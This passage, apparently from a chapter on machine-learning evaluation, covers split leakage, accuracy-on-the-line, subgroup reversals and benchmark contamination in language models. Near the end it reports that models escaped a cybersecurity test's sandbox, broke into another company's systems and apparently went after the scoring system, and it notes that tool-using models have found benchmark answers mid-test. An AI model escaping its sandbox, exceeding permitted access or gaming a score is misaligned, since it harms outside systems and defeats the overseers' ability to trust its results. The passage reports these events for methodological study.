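Shintani also trained a very small language model on all 10,000 sums. It got 92 percent of two-digit sums right, but only 0.08 percent of the same sums written with an extra zero, such as 049+007. It got 0.02 percent of true three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds right, although its training data contained every rule needed for them. A random split of the two-digit sums couldn't have revealed this failure, because every test sum would have had the same layout as the training sums. When Shintani added the longer layout to the training data, accuracy rose to 44 percent on the rewritten sums but remained at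 zero on the true three-digit sums.

Even a grouped split can leak if the groups don't match what the examples have in common. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes such a failure in a project to sort patients' messages to Rwandan health centres by urgency. For the first dataset, a program generated a million messages by combining 184 phrases about symptoms with various openings, times and closing lines. One of the splits held out whole "families" of messages, and no evaluation message matched a training message exactly. But all 114,321 evaluation messages used a symptom phrase that was also in the training data, and the phrase determined the label. The project's records had shown this overlap from the beginning, but nobody had noticed it.

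Holding out whole phrases didn't fully solve the problem. Many symptoms had one phrase for patients to use and another for their relatives. By one count, which Bayizere marks as not reproducible, a split by phrase could have separated the two versions for 60 of 61 symptoms. A search for similar text would have missed most of these pairs because their wording differs from the first letter. The solution was to use the authors' record of which phrases described the same symptom. A project that received the phrases without this record could have checked for overlap, found none and still had the leak.

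Near-copies also make a test look more precise than it is, as do the ten sentences from each TIMIT speaker. One of the project's later evaluation sets had 17,942 messages built from only nine sentences. The 95 percent margin of error would be 1.0 percentage point if all the messages were independent, but with only nine independent cases it is 45 points.

### When a harder split is the wrong test

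A lower score isn't necessarily a better estimate. In the clinic where 30 percent of cases are known patients, a split by patient would understate accuracy by 4.5 points. The adversarial splits of Søgaard and colleagues gave scores that were too low on three of the seven tasks. On the emoji task, the model did worse than the baseline on those splits but better on the next day's tweets. Zech and colleagues point out that a model can even do better at an outside hospital than on its own test set, for instance if a doctor there selected and labeled especially clear cases.

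Leaving out a source also removes useful training data. Suppose a developer wants to use a pneumonia model only at the NIH and Mount Sinai. A model trained on images from both has an AUC of 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. Leaving each hospital out of training in turn and testing on it gives 0.717 and 0.695. Those figures would be useful to a third hospital, but they underestimate how well the developer's model would work at these two.

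Showing that a model works at new hospitals in general is also hard, because each hospital counts as only one case. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any independent scores between 0 and 1, gives a 95 percent margin of 33 points for the average accuracy at a new source when 17 sources are tested. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 740 sources. The actual uncertainty is smaller if the scores are similar, but Fomin's results varied widely. Institutions that share their data may also differ from those that don't.

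Some shortcuts work at every source. For example, a model that detects chest drains instead of the disease they treat could do well at a new hospital and still miss untreated patients. Zech and colleagues warn that such models may generalize well but have little clinical value.

No split can test a kind of case that nobody collected. The NIH images, for example, date from 1992 to 2015, so dividing them differently would not show how a model handles COVID-19.

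### From the claim to the split

The formula for known and new patients suggests that the test should contain familiar and unfamiliar cases in the same proportions as the intended use. A developer can start by writing down the claim and listing what will be new when the model is used, such as the patient, the year or the hospital. The two sides of the split must not share anything that will always be new, but they can share whatever will stay the same.

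| Claim about the model | What the split keeps apart | What both sides may still share |
|---|---|---|
| It works on further X-rays of patients in the records | Individual X-rays | Patients, scanners, hospital and period |
| It works on new patients at this hospital | Patients | Scanners, hospital and period |
| It will work on next year's new patients here | Patients and periods | Hospital and most of its equipment |
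| It works at hospitals that supplied no training data | Hospitals | Practices common to all the hospitals |

If the model will be used on both known and new patients, the tester can weight its accuracy on each group by that group's expected share, as in the clinic example.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a similar rule for programs that read invoices and bank statements. A random split by page can overestimate accuracy because pages from the same statement or template end up in both the training and test sets. Lonkar recommends keeping all pages from the highest practical unit, such as a customer, a supplier or a family of templates, in the same set. He also recommends publishing at least three results: one for new documents from known templates, one for unseen templates or institutions, and one for later periods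 or different scanning conditions. The proposal is theoretical and reports no measurements, but separate results like these would have exposed the problem with the pooled score of 0.931 for pneumonia.

The validation set should be split off by the same rule as the test set. Zech and colleagues used early stopping, with validation images from the same hospitals as the training data. This is standard practice, but it can favor a network that recognizes the hospital over one that recognizes the disease. To support a claim about performance at new hospitals, the developer needs to keep at least one hospital out of training for validation and another for the final test. Lonkar adds that an institution no longer counts as new once developers have used its samples to adapt the system.

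## Whether held-out accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere, 2020 to 2026

To hold out a whole hospital, a developer needs data from several. Many developers have data from only one source and must decide how far to trust an ordinary held-out score elsewhere. Researchers call data from the same distribution as the training data *in-distribution* and other data *out-of-distribution*. Since 2020 they have reported two kinds of result that are hard to reconcile. Models with equal in-distribution scores can behave very differently out of distribution, yet across thousands of models, in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores often rise together in a highly regular pattern.

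### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these models the developer gets then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training like a network's starting values.

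Suppose the task is to tell ships from trucks, and every ship in the collection is on water and every truck is on a road. One model relies on the object's shape and another on the background. Both classify every held-out image correctly, however large the test set is. On new images where the background is unrelated to the object, the model that uses shape is still always right, and the one that uses the background is right half the time. Even if the test set included a few ships on land or trucks on ferries, they would lower the second model's score only slightly.

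D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from a conflict between the held-out score and the intended use. In one collection of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, and a network relied heavily on the ink. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the rest of the image, in which case a model needs them to get the best possible held-out score, and every copy of the network would have the same fault. In the ship example, a model with the right behavior and the best score exists, but neither training nor testing favors it.

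To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly, varying only choices that left the held-out score unchanged, such as the seed. They then ran *stress tests*, which measured accuracy on separate subgroups, on data with a particular shift, or on inputs altered in one respect. The copies' results differed in every area tested: computer vision, medical imaging, language, and predictions from health records. If the new conditions were simply harder, all the copies should have lost about the same amount of accuracy. Even models that differed only in their seed could rely on different shortcuts. A stress test of one copy is therefore weak evidence about another, and a developer who retrains a model needs to repeat the test.

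*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) shows how much models with equal held-out accuracy can differ on data from elsewhere. Miller and colleagues tested models on Camelyon17, a dataset in the WILDS benchmark, where the task is to detect tumors in patches of tissue and the out-of-distribution test data come from a new hospital. Among models with 95 percent accuracy in distribution, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. These models differed in design as well as random seed. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each design over ten training runs, so differences in seed can't fully explain it.

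Part of the spread may come from the test set, because patches from one slide or hospital resemble one another, as sentences from one TIMIT speaker do. To study this, Miller and colleagues replaced varied CIFAR-10 images with many altered copies of a few images. The spread grew much more when they did this to the test set than to the training set.

None of this explains why a model would learn to use the background instead of the shape. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied that question in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using linear classifiers on tasks easy enough that one would expect them to succeed. They found that spurious correlations skew the data both geometrically and statistically, and that either skew can lead ordinary training to produce a classifier that relies on the spurious feature.

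### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for the held-out score also comes from Miller and colleagues. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on a held-out test set and on out-of-distribution data. For each pair of data sets, they plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. On most of these plots, the points lay close to a straight line.

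The axes use the *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84.1 percent becomes 1, and 97.7 percent becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100 percent, where a gain of one point eliminates a large share of the remaining errors. A line on this plot has the form

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

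If the slope a is 1 and the intercept b is −0.45, close to the shift between the old and rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, a model that scores 84.1 percent on the old data scores 70.9 percent on the new data, and one that scores 97.7 percent on the old data scores 93.9 percent on the new. The drops are about 13 and 4 percentage points, but both equal 0.45 on the probit scale.

The table lists some of the fits. R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy, on the probit scale, that the line accounts for.

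| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
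| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is especially relevant to rare cases because the new score was accuracy in the region where the model did worst. Better average performance did not come at the expense of that region. When Miller and colleagues varied model size or training time, or used only 1 to 80 percent of the training data, models moved along the CIFAR-10 line but hardly ever off it.

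Older theory had not predicted such regularity. It bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a measure of the distance between the two distributions, so it can predict the new accuracy precisely only if it is almost the same as the old one. Miller and colleagues found new accuracies that were much lower than the old ones but still highly predictable.

### Using the line

A developer choosing among models does not need to know the position of the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on new data, since any upward slope preserves the ranking. The line is less helpful when models have similar accuracy. Suppose accuracies on the new data have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the probit scale and R² is 0.99. The models then scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 1.4 percentage points at 90 percent accuracy. If the slope is about 1, a model with a one-point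 lead on the held-out set has only about a 70 percent chance of also being ahead on the new data.

To predict the accuracy itself, the developer needs the slope and intercept, and finding them normally requires labeled data from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses unlabeled data instead, by measuring how often pairs of models agree with each other. When their agreement in distribution and out of distribution also follows a line, its slope is close to that of the accuracy line, so it can help to predict accuracy. However, models also agree when they make the same mistake, and without labels the developer can't distinguish this from agreement on the correct answer.

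More recent results on model selection are mixed. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compares ways of choosing a model that must recognize new combinations of familiar attributes. Validation accuracy on familiar combinations was usually a better guide than validation accuracy on one combination kept out of training, perhaps because one combination is too small a sample of new ones. Choosing by accuracy on familiar combinations still left an average gap of 9.26 percent between the chosen model's accuracy and the best accuracy reached at any point in training. *Neural Coherence* (2025) examines the choice between training data sets for a different target task. It found validation accuracy to be a poor guide and concludes overall that nobody can know in advance whether it will track accuracy on the target.

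### Why a line appears, and when it should not

Miller and colleagues give a simple theoretical model in which the line follows from a short calculation. Labels y are +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input x has d coordinates, its mean is y·μ, and each coordinate has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, answers with the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩. Since y·⟨θ, x⟩ has mean ⟨θ, μ⟩ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(⟨θ, μ⟩/σ), or

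Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) = ⟨θ, μ⟩ / σ.

In the new data, the mean changes from μ to α·μ + β·Δ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise changes from σ to γ·σ. The same calculation gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · ⟨θ, Δ⟩.

Only the last term can move a classifier off the line. A random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so ⟨θ, Δ⟩ is typically about 1/√d. The researchers' simulation used 100,000 dimensions, which makes the inner product about 0.003 and puts every linear classifier almost exactly on a line with slope α/γ. Nearest-neighbour and other nonlinear models followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof doesn't cover them.

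The crucial assumption is that the direction of the shift Δ is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. Miller and colleagues point out that the relation can become highly nonlinear if an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ. A spurious correlation can have a similar effect without an adversary. If the models learned to rely on the background, and the background changes at the new location, ⟨θ, Δ⟩ is no longer small and differs from model to model.

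If the data vary more in some directions than in others, the linear relationship no longer holds when equal noise is added in all directions, even in this simple setting. Miller and colleagues tested this on real images by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test set. R² was only 0.44 with equal noise in all directions, but 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. This is good support for one part of the theory, but it doesn't explain why the relationship holds under fog or why there is none on Camelyon17.

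Pretraining can also move models off the line, because the additional data may contain information about the shift. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the wildlife photographs followed a different trend from networks trained only on those photographs, but pretrained networks stayed on the original line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without further training, the networks lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test set than the line predicted. A line fitted to one kind of model may therefore mispredict the accuracy of another.

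### Curved and reversed relations

If a spurious correlation affects only some groups, accuracy on those groups can follow a curve instead of a line. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found such curves between accuracy on majority and minority subgroups, and the curves were more pronounced when the spurious correlation in the training data was stronger.

The example of ships and trucks shows how a curve can arise. Suppose 95 percent of images have the usual background, and a network first learns to classify images by background. Its accuracy rises from 50 to 95 percent on these images and falls from 50 to 5 percent on the rest. It then learns shapes, and the two accuracies rise to 99 and 80 percent. Overall held-out accuracy rises throughout, from 50 to 90.5 and then to 98 percent. Someone who compared only networks from the first stage would conclude that accuracy on images with unusual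 backgrounds falls as overall accuracy rises, while someone who compared only later networks would conclude that the two rise together.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the relation can reverse, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Wrong labels in the training data can be enough to cause this when combined with *nuisance features*, which don't help to predict the label. Spurious features can also cause it, because models tend to rely on them more than on genuine but more complex signals. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error that depends on the noise and the nuisance features.

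A model can fit wrong labels only if something distinguishes the mislabeled examples from the rest, and nuisance features can do this. The weight it puts on them may do little harm as long as they vary as they did in training. Two hypothetical linear classifiers, in a setting like that of Miller and colleagues, show what can happen when they don't. The first puts no weight on nuisance features and is right on 93.3 percent of cases before and after a shift that affects only these features. The second has trained longer and learned the real signal better, and is right on 97.7 percent of cases before the shift, but it has also fitted the wrong labels. If the shift moves its output by three standard deviations toward one class, it will get almost all of that class right but only 16 percent of the other, for an accuracy of 58 percent.

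Besides label noise, the reversal in this example requires that the models fit the noise, that the nuisance features change in the new setting, and that the models that rely most on those features score higher on held-out data. If fitting wrong labels lowers the held-out score, as it did in Arpit and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary validation set will give some warning.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

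The satellite and wildlife results might suggest that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the line can conceal them. A positive relation over a whole data set may be the sum of a strongly positive relation on some examples and a negative one on others. Their method, OODSelect, searches for the second kind:

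1. Train many different models on the in-distribution data and measure their held-out accuracy.
2. Record which out-of-distribution examples each model gets right.
3. Fix a number S and look for the S examples on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with held-out accuracy across the models.

Checking every subset would take far too long, so the researchers gave each example a weight between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to lower the correlation. They added a penalty to keep the sum of the weights close to S, and repeated the search for many values of S.

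They applied it to seven test settings, with 710 to 4,200 models for each. They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the correlation for the full data, then the largest subset with a reversal. *Rank correlation* uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| New data | Full correlation | Size of subset | Share of data | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
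|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
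| Sketches instead of photographs and paintings (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

In two of the seven rows, the rank correlation is positive, so better models still tended to rank higher on those subsets. The reversal in those two rows depends on how far apart the models' accuracies were, and perhaps on a few unusual models. The evidence is strongest for the X-rays, where both correlations were about −0.99 on a subset of 30,000 images, or 42 percent of the data.

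MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* brought the paper to a wider audience with a stronger claim. In it, the co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". These percentages are the rounded shares of the sketches and the X-rays for which held-out accuracy and accuracy on the subset were negatively correlated across all the models, which doesn't establish that the best model became the worst. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the model with the higher held-out accuracy does worse on the subset in about 60 percent of pairs at a correlation of −0.3, and in about 65 percent at −0.46, the value for 77 percent of the X-rays. The claim is close to correct for up to about 56 percent of the X-rays, where the correlation was still about −0.97, but not for 6 percent of the sketches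 or 77 percent of the X-rays.

How poorly the models did on the "worst" examples also varied by dataset. All the models still did better than chance on the examples selected from Camelyon17, but some did no better than chance on the wildlife subset.

### Choosing the subset after seeing the answers

Someone who picks examples after seeing the results can reverse the ranking of two models on almost any data, even when no spurious correlation is involved. Suppose model A is right on 90 percent of cases and model B on 85 percent. Both are right on 80 percent, only A on 10 percent, only B on 5 percent, and neither on the rest. Removing the cases that only A gets right leaves 90 percent of the data, on which A's accuracy is 88.9 percent and B's is 94.4 percent.

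This also makes the size of a subset hard to interpret. B does better on only 5 percent of the cases, and the subset is large because it includes all the cases on which the models do equally well. The same applies to OODSelect, because adding examples that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, hardly changes the correlation. Such examples can be common, as Mania and colleagues found for ImageNet. So the 77 percent for X-rays is not the share of patients for whom better models do worse.

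With many models, chance can produce a strong correlation too. Suppose 1,000 models are tested on 10,000 images, and correctness on each image is unrelated to held-out accuracy. By chance, correctness on about half the images will correlate slightly negatively with held-out accuracy. These small effects add up, so accuracy on those 5,000 images will have a correlation of about −0.87 with held-out accuracy. For a new set of models, the expected correlation on the same images is zero.

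Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this kind of chance result by testing on held-out models. They used 60 percent of the models to choose the examples, 20 percent to adjust the search, and the last 20 percent to calculate the reported correlations. In a stricter version, they kept whole families of network designs apart. The correlations changed in strength, but the researchers report that the conclusions did not change. A correlation of −0.99 on held-out models can't be an accident of the models used for the search. But the models shared their training data, so they probably also shared many mistakes.

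Salaudeen and colleagues also tested other ways of choosing examples. Random subsets kept a strongly positive correlation, as did many subsets chosen for being least similar to the training images. The examples that models got wrong most often usually had a correlation near zero, and the researchers take this as evidence that their method isn't merely finding difficult or mislabeled cases. But accuracy can't vary much with anything on examples that nearly every model gets wrong, so the comparison doesn't rule out mislabeled cases on which the models differ. If better models recognize the true class more often, they will match a wrong label less often. In a task with two classes, the rate of matching the wrong label is exactly one minus the rate of recognizing the true class. Hospitals also apply labels differently, as Zech and colleagues found for pneumonia.

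The researchers chose the subset and calculated the final correlations on the same images, so even with held-out models, the results show only that better models tend to fail on these particular images. Whether the pattern would recur on new images depends on whether the subset corresponds to some recognizable kind of case, and the evidence for that is weaker. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, but that is to be expected when the searches use the same models' answers.

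For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues also had medical and demographic records. The selected images differed from the full set in sex, race, support devices and some conditions. They report that one category of pleural condition, affecting the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68 percent of the selected images and 61 percent of the full set, a difference too small to identify the subset by itself. They also found that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest area. This is the most useful finding for a hospital, because it can check those patients separately. For the other collections, language and vision models produced inconsistent descriptions, and the researchers add that people may be unable to see or name some of the features involved.

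In one version of their abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive relation is "often" an artifact of combining different examples. In the conference proceedings, they make the more limited claim that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better. The line still correctly describes average accuracy on the full data, but it doesn't show that every group benefits when the average improves.

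### From a score to a claim about use

In psychology, a test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure, such as intelligence or anxiety. A precise test can still lack it. Salaudeen and colleagues make this criticism of benchmarks for robustness to spurious correlations in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that if better in-distribution accuracy reliably improves out-of-distribution accuracy, the new data don't contain the harmful changes in spurious correlations that the benchmark was built to test. A method that does well on such a benchmark may not be especially robust to those changes.

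This is a sound objection to one use of these benchmarks, but the line is just as useful for someone whose new data resemble the benchmark's. A conservation group that puts cameras in new places needs accuracy in those places, whatever the test was meant to measure. The reasoning could also become circular. If researchers accept only data without a line as a valid test of spurious correlations, a line can never count as evidence that such correlations do little harm. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in the new data as a whole. They reply that a bias found in both settings can look harmless on average while reducing accuracy for the people it affects.

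A hospital might want to use a held-out score of 95 percent to claim that a model will detect disease in its own patients. Hoeffding's inequality supports the score only for more data from the original source, and a larger test set from that source can't establish the other things the claim requires. Someone must have measured how accuracy changes under a similar shift, using similar models. The hospital's trained model must also fall close to the trend line from those measurements, and results on Camelyon17 show that it may not. The labels must record what the doctors need to know, and the average must give suitable weight to the patients whose missed diagnoses would do the most harm.

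Using the model can also change its inputs. The skin lesions had ink around them because a doctor had already judged them. In a clinic that used the network to help make that judgment, the photographs would usually have no ink, even if the patients, camera and diseases stayed the same.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest writing each requirement as a *contract*, an explicit statement of expected behavior that a test could prove false. For the skin network, one contract would be that adding or removing ink doesn't change the diagnosis. A developer can check this with pairs of photographs that differ only in the ink. If the diagnosis changes, the network has broken the contract, even if its held-out accuracy is excellent.

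## Language models and tests that may not be held out

A split works only if the test examples are kept out of the training data, and the person testing a language model often can't ensure that. Developers train these models to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the web, and then train them further on questions and worked answers. Most benchmarks are also on the web, many with solutions. *Contamination* is leakage in which test questions or answers appear in a language model's training data. Most leading developers keep that data secret, so an outside tester usually can't check it for contamination.

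If a model has trained on the test questions, the guarantee for a test score no longer holds, and a larger test doesn't help. The score mixes the model's accuracy on questions it has seen with its accuracy on new ones, and testers rarely know what share it has seen. Suppose a model scores 80 percent. If it has seen none of the questions, 80 percent is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new ones. If it has seen a fifth of them and gets all of those right, its accuracy on the new questions is 75 percent. If it has seen half and gets all of those right, its accuracy on the new questions is 60 percent.

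### Searching the training data for copies

A developer with access to the training data can search it for text from the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such searches find exact copies but miss reworded questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much they miss, using Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. The researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of text, consisting of a 1 percent sample of the web-scale data and all the data from the later training stages. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question. A language model then judged whether a passage posed the same task, posed a broader task that included it, or supplied the key idea. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short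 Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does this with different code.

They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76 percent of those in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9 percent for CodeForces and 0.6 percent for MBPP. They also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data from a late training stage. The Olmo team, which had reported results on ZebraLogic, has since corrected this.

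Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, to see whether this would raise its scores. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent, both on that half and on the half left out of the training. It stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles, so the researchers call the gain *shallow generalization*. But the detective puzzles are a poor check, because Olmo 3 did little better than chance on them both before and after the training. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, while training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy even on HumanEval, a separate set of Python tasks, from 55 to 67 percent, which looks more like ordinary learning.

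In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed 500 rewritten MuSR questions into 10,000 training examples, four for each question in one half of the benchmark. Three models then scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than they did after training without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because training without the duplicates lowered its accuracy. The researchers based the rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples on MBPP, whose basic exercises are common on the web, but they found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment therefore shows the effect duplicates can have at that rate, but it doesn't measure how inflated the published MuSR scores are.

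Improvement on the half without duplicates counts as generalization under the definitions of held-out testing, because those are new questions from the same source. The score is misleading only when people treat it as a measure of general reasoning, or use it to compare models that had different amounts of task-specific training. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. This would reduce the differences in training, but a model that had memorized the answers would still have an advantage.

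A tester without the training data can still look for signs that a model was trained on test questions, such as an unusually high probability for a question's exact wording. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that these signals can be weak in modern models. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training on worked solutions to test questions can leave little detectable evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that such methods detect past contamination and cannot certify that a benchmark will stay clean.

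### New questions in the old style

Another check is to write a new test that resembles the old one, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a new test modelled on GSM8k, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems from 2021. People wrote 2,108 problems without using language models, and other people checked and solved them. The researchers kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

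A harder test would have lowered scores even without contamination, as happened with ImageNet, so the researchers checked whether the new problems were harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, which is within the margin of error of the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two early models trained only on data from before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both sets.

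Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The drops were systematic in some model families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorized it. But even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of GSM1k.

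With 1,205 problems, the margin of error for a model with 80 percent accuracy is 2.3 points on the new set alone, so a drop of a point or two in a single model means little. A pattern across a whole family of models is better evidence. Zhang, Da and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' good results. The developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not GSM8k was in their training data. They favored the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seemed unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for that model alone.

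A parallel test can detect memorized answers, but not practice that helps equally with old and new questions of the same type. In the MuSR experiment, after training on exact copies of half the questions, Olmo 3 scored 87.9 percent on that half and 87.3 percent on the other. Comparing the two halves would have shown no sign of contamination, although both scores were more than 21 points higher than before training.

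### Questions dated after training

A tester can also use questions that appeared after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming problems with their publication dates. Some models did worse on problems published after their cutoff. Many researchers took this as evidence that the models had memorized earlier problems.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that this drop depends heavily on how the questions are written. They had a language model turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions, covering 26 months, and tested eight models with different cutoffs. Accuracy was an average of 2.2 points higher for papers published after the cutoff (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8), though it should have been lower if having seen a paper helped. They then made fill-in-the-blank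 questions from the abstracts of mathematics and physics papers. After the cutoff, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on one set of these questions, and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on another.

When a language model rewrote the LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions, the clear drop after the cutoff disappeared. But on multiple-choice questions about news events, rewriting only reduced the drop for GPT-4o-mini from 7.6 to 5.0 points.

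The absence of a drop can't prove that a model hasn't seen the material. Zhang, Dev and colleagues took 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5 percent of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5 percent of the rewritten ones. Some of the rewritten questions may be better because remembering the paper no longer helps much, but an experiment with only 40 papers can't settle this.

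Differences in difficulty also complicate the comparison. If contamination adds five points to a model's accuracy on older questions, and the newer ones are easier by the same amount, accuracy will stay level across the cutoff. The researchers suspect that a similar difference in difficulty may explain the puzzling rise in their own data. Dated questions are also useful only for a short time, because the next generation of models may train on them.

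### Private tests and answers found during the test

Keeping the questions secret seems to be the obvious solution. But Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that it prevents only one of five ways in which information about the answers can reach a model:

| Type | What reaches the model | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | Keep the test private |
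| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the question | Control the sources, or require several to be combined |
| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks it to predict | Ask about events still undecided at the cutoff |
| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details |
| Acquired | The answer, which it finds during the test | Isolate the model and review what it did |

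A private medical test based on published case reports, for instance, is exposed to the second type from the start, because the reports are probably in the training data. The classification is a helpful checklist, but people may apply it differently. When two outside coders used it to assess published evaluations, their median agreement was only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about when a category applied.

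A private test can still enter training data directly, because testers usually have to send the questions to a company's servers to evaluate its model. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this with GSM1k. They believed that companies don't normally train on such data, but kept some finished problems back in case the rest leaked. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that benchmarks with restricted access may also enter training data indirectly, for example when one model trains on another's output.

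Acquired contamination, in which a model finds the answers during the test, is a newer problem because it requires a model that can use tools. Some coding tests have included a project's later history, where a model could look up the official fix. Other models have found benchmark answers through web search. Contamination can therefore vary from run to run, so a test's creators can't guarantee clean results when someone else runs it.

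In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI first reported that they had reached an answer key, while an independent investigation concluded that they had been targeting the scoring system. The incident shows that isolation can fail against a capable model, but Angulo and colleagues stress that it was a single case, with safety settings deliberately relaxed, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

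### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

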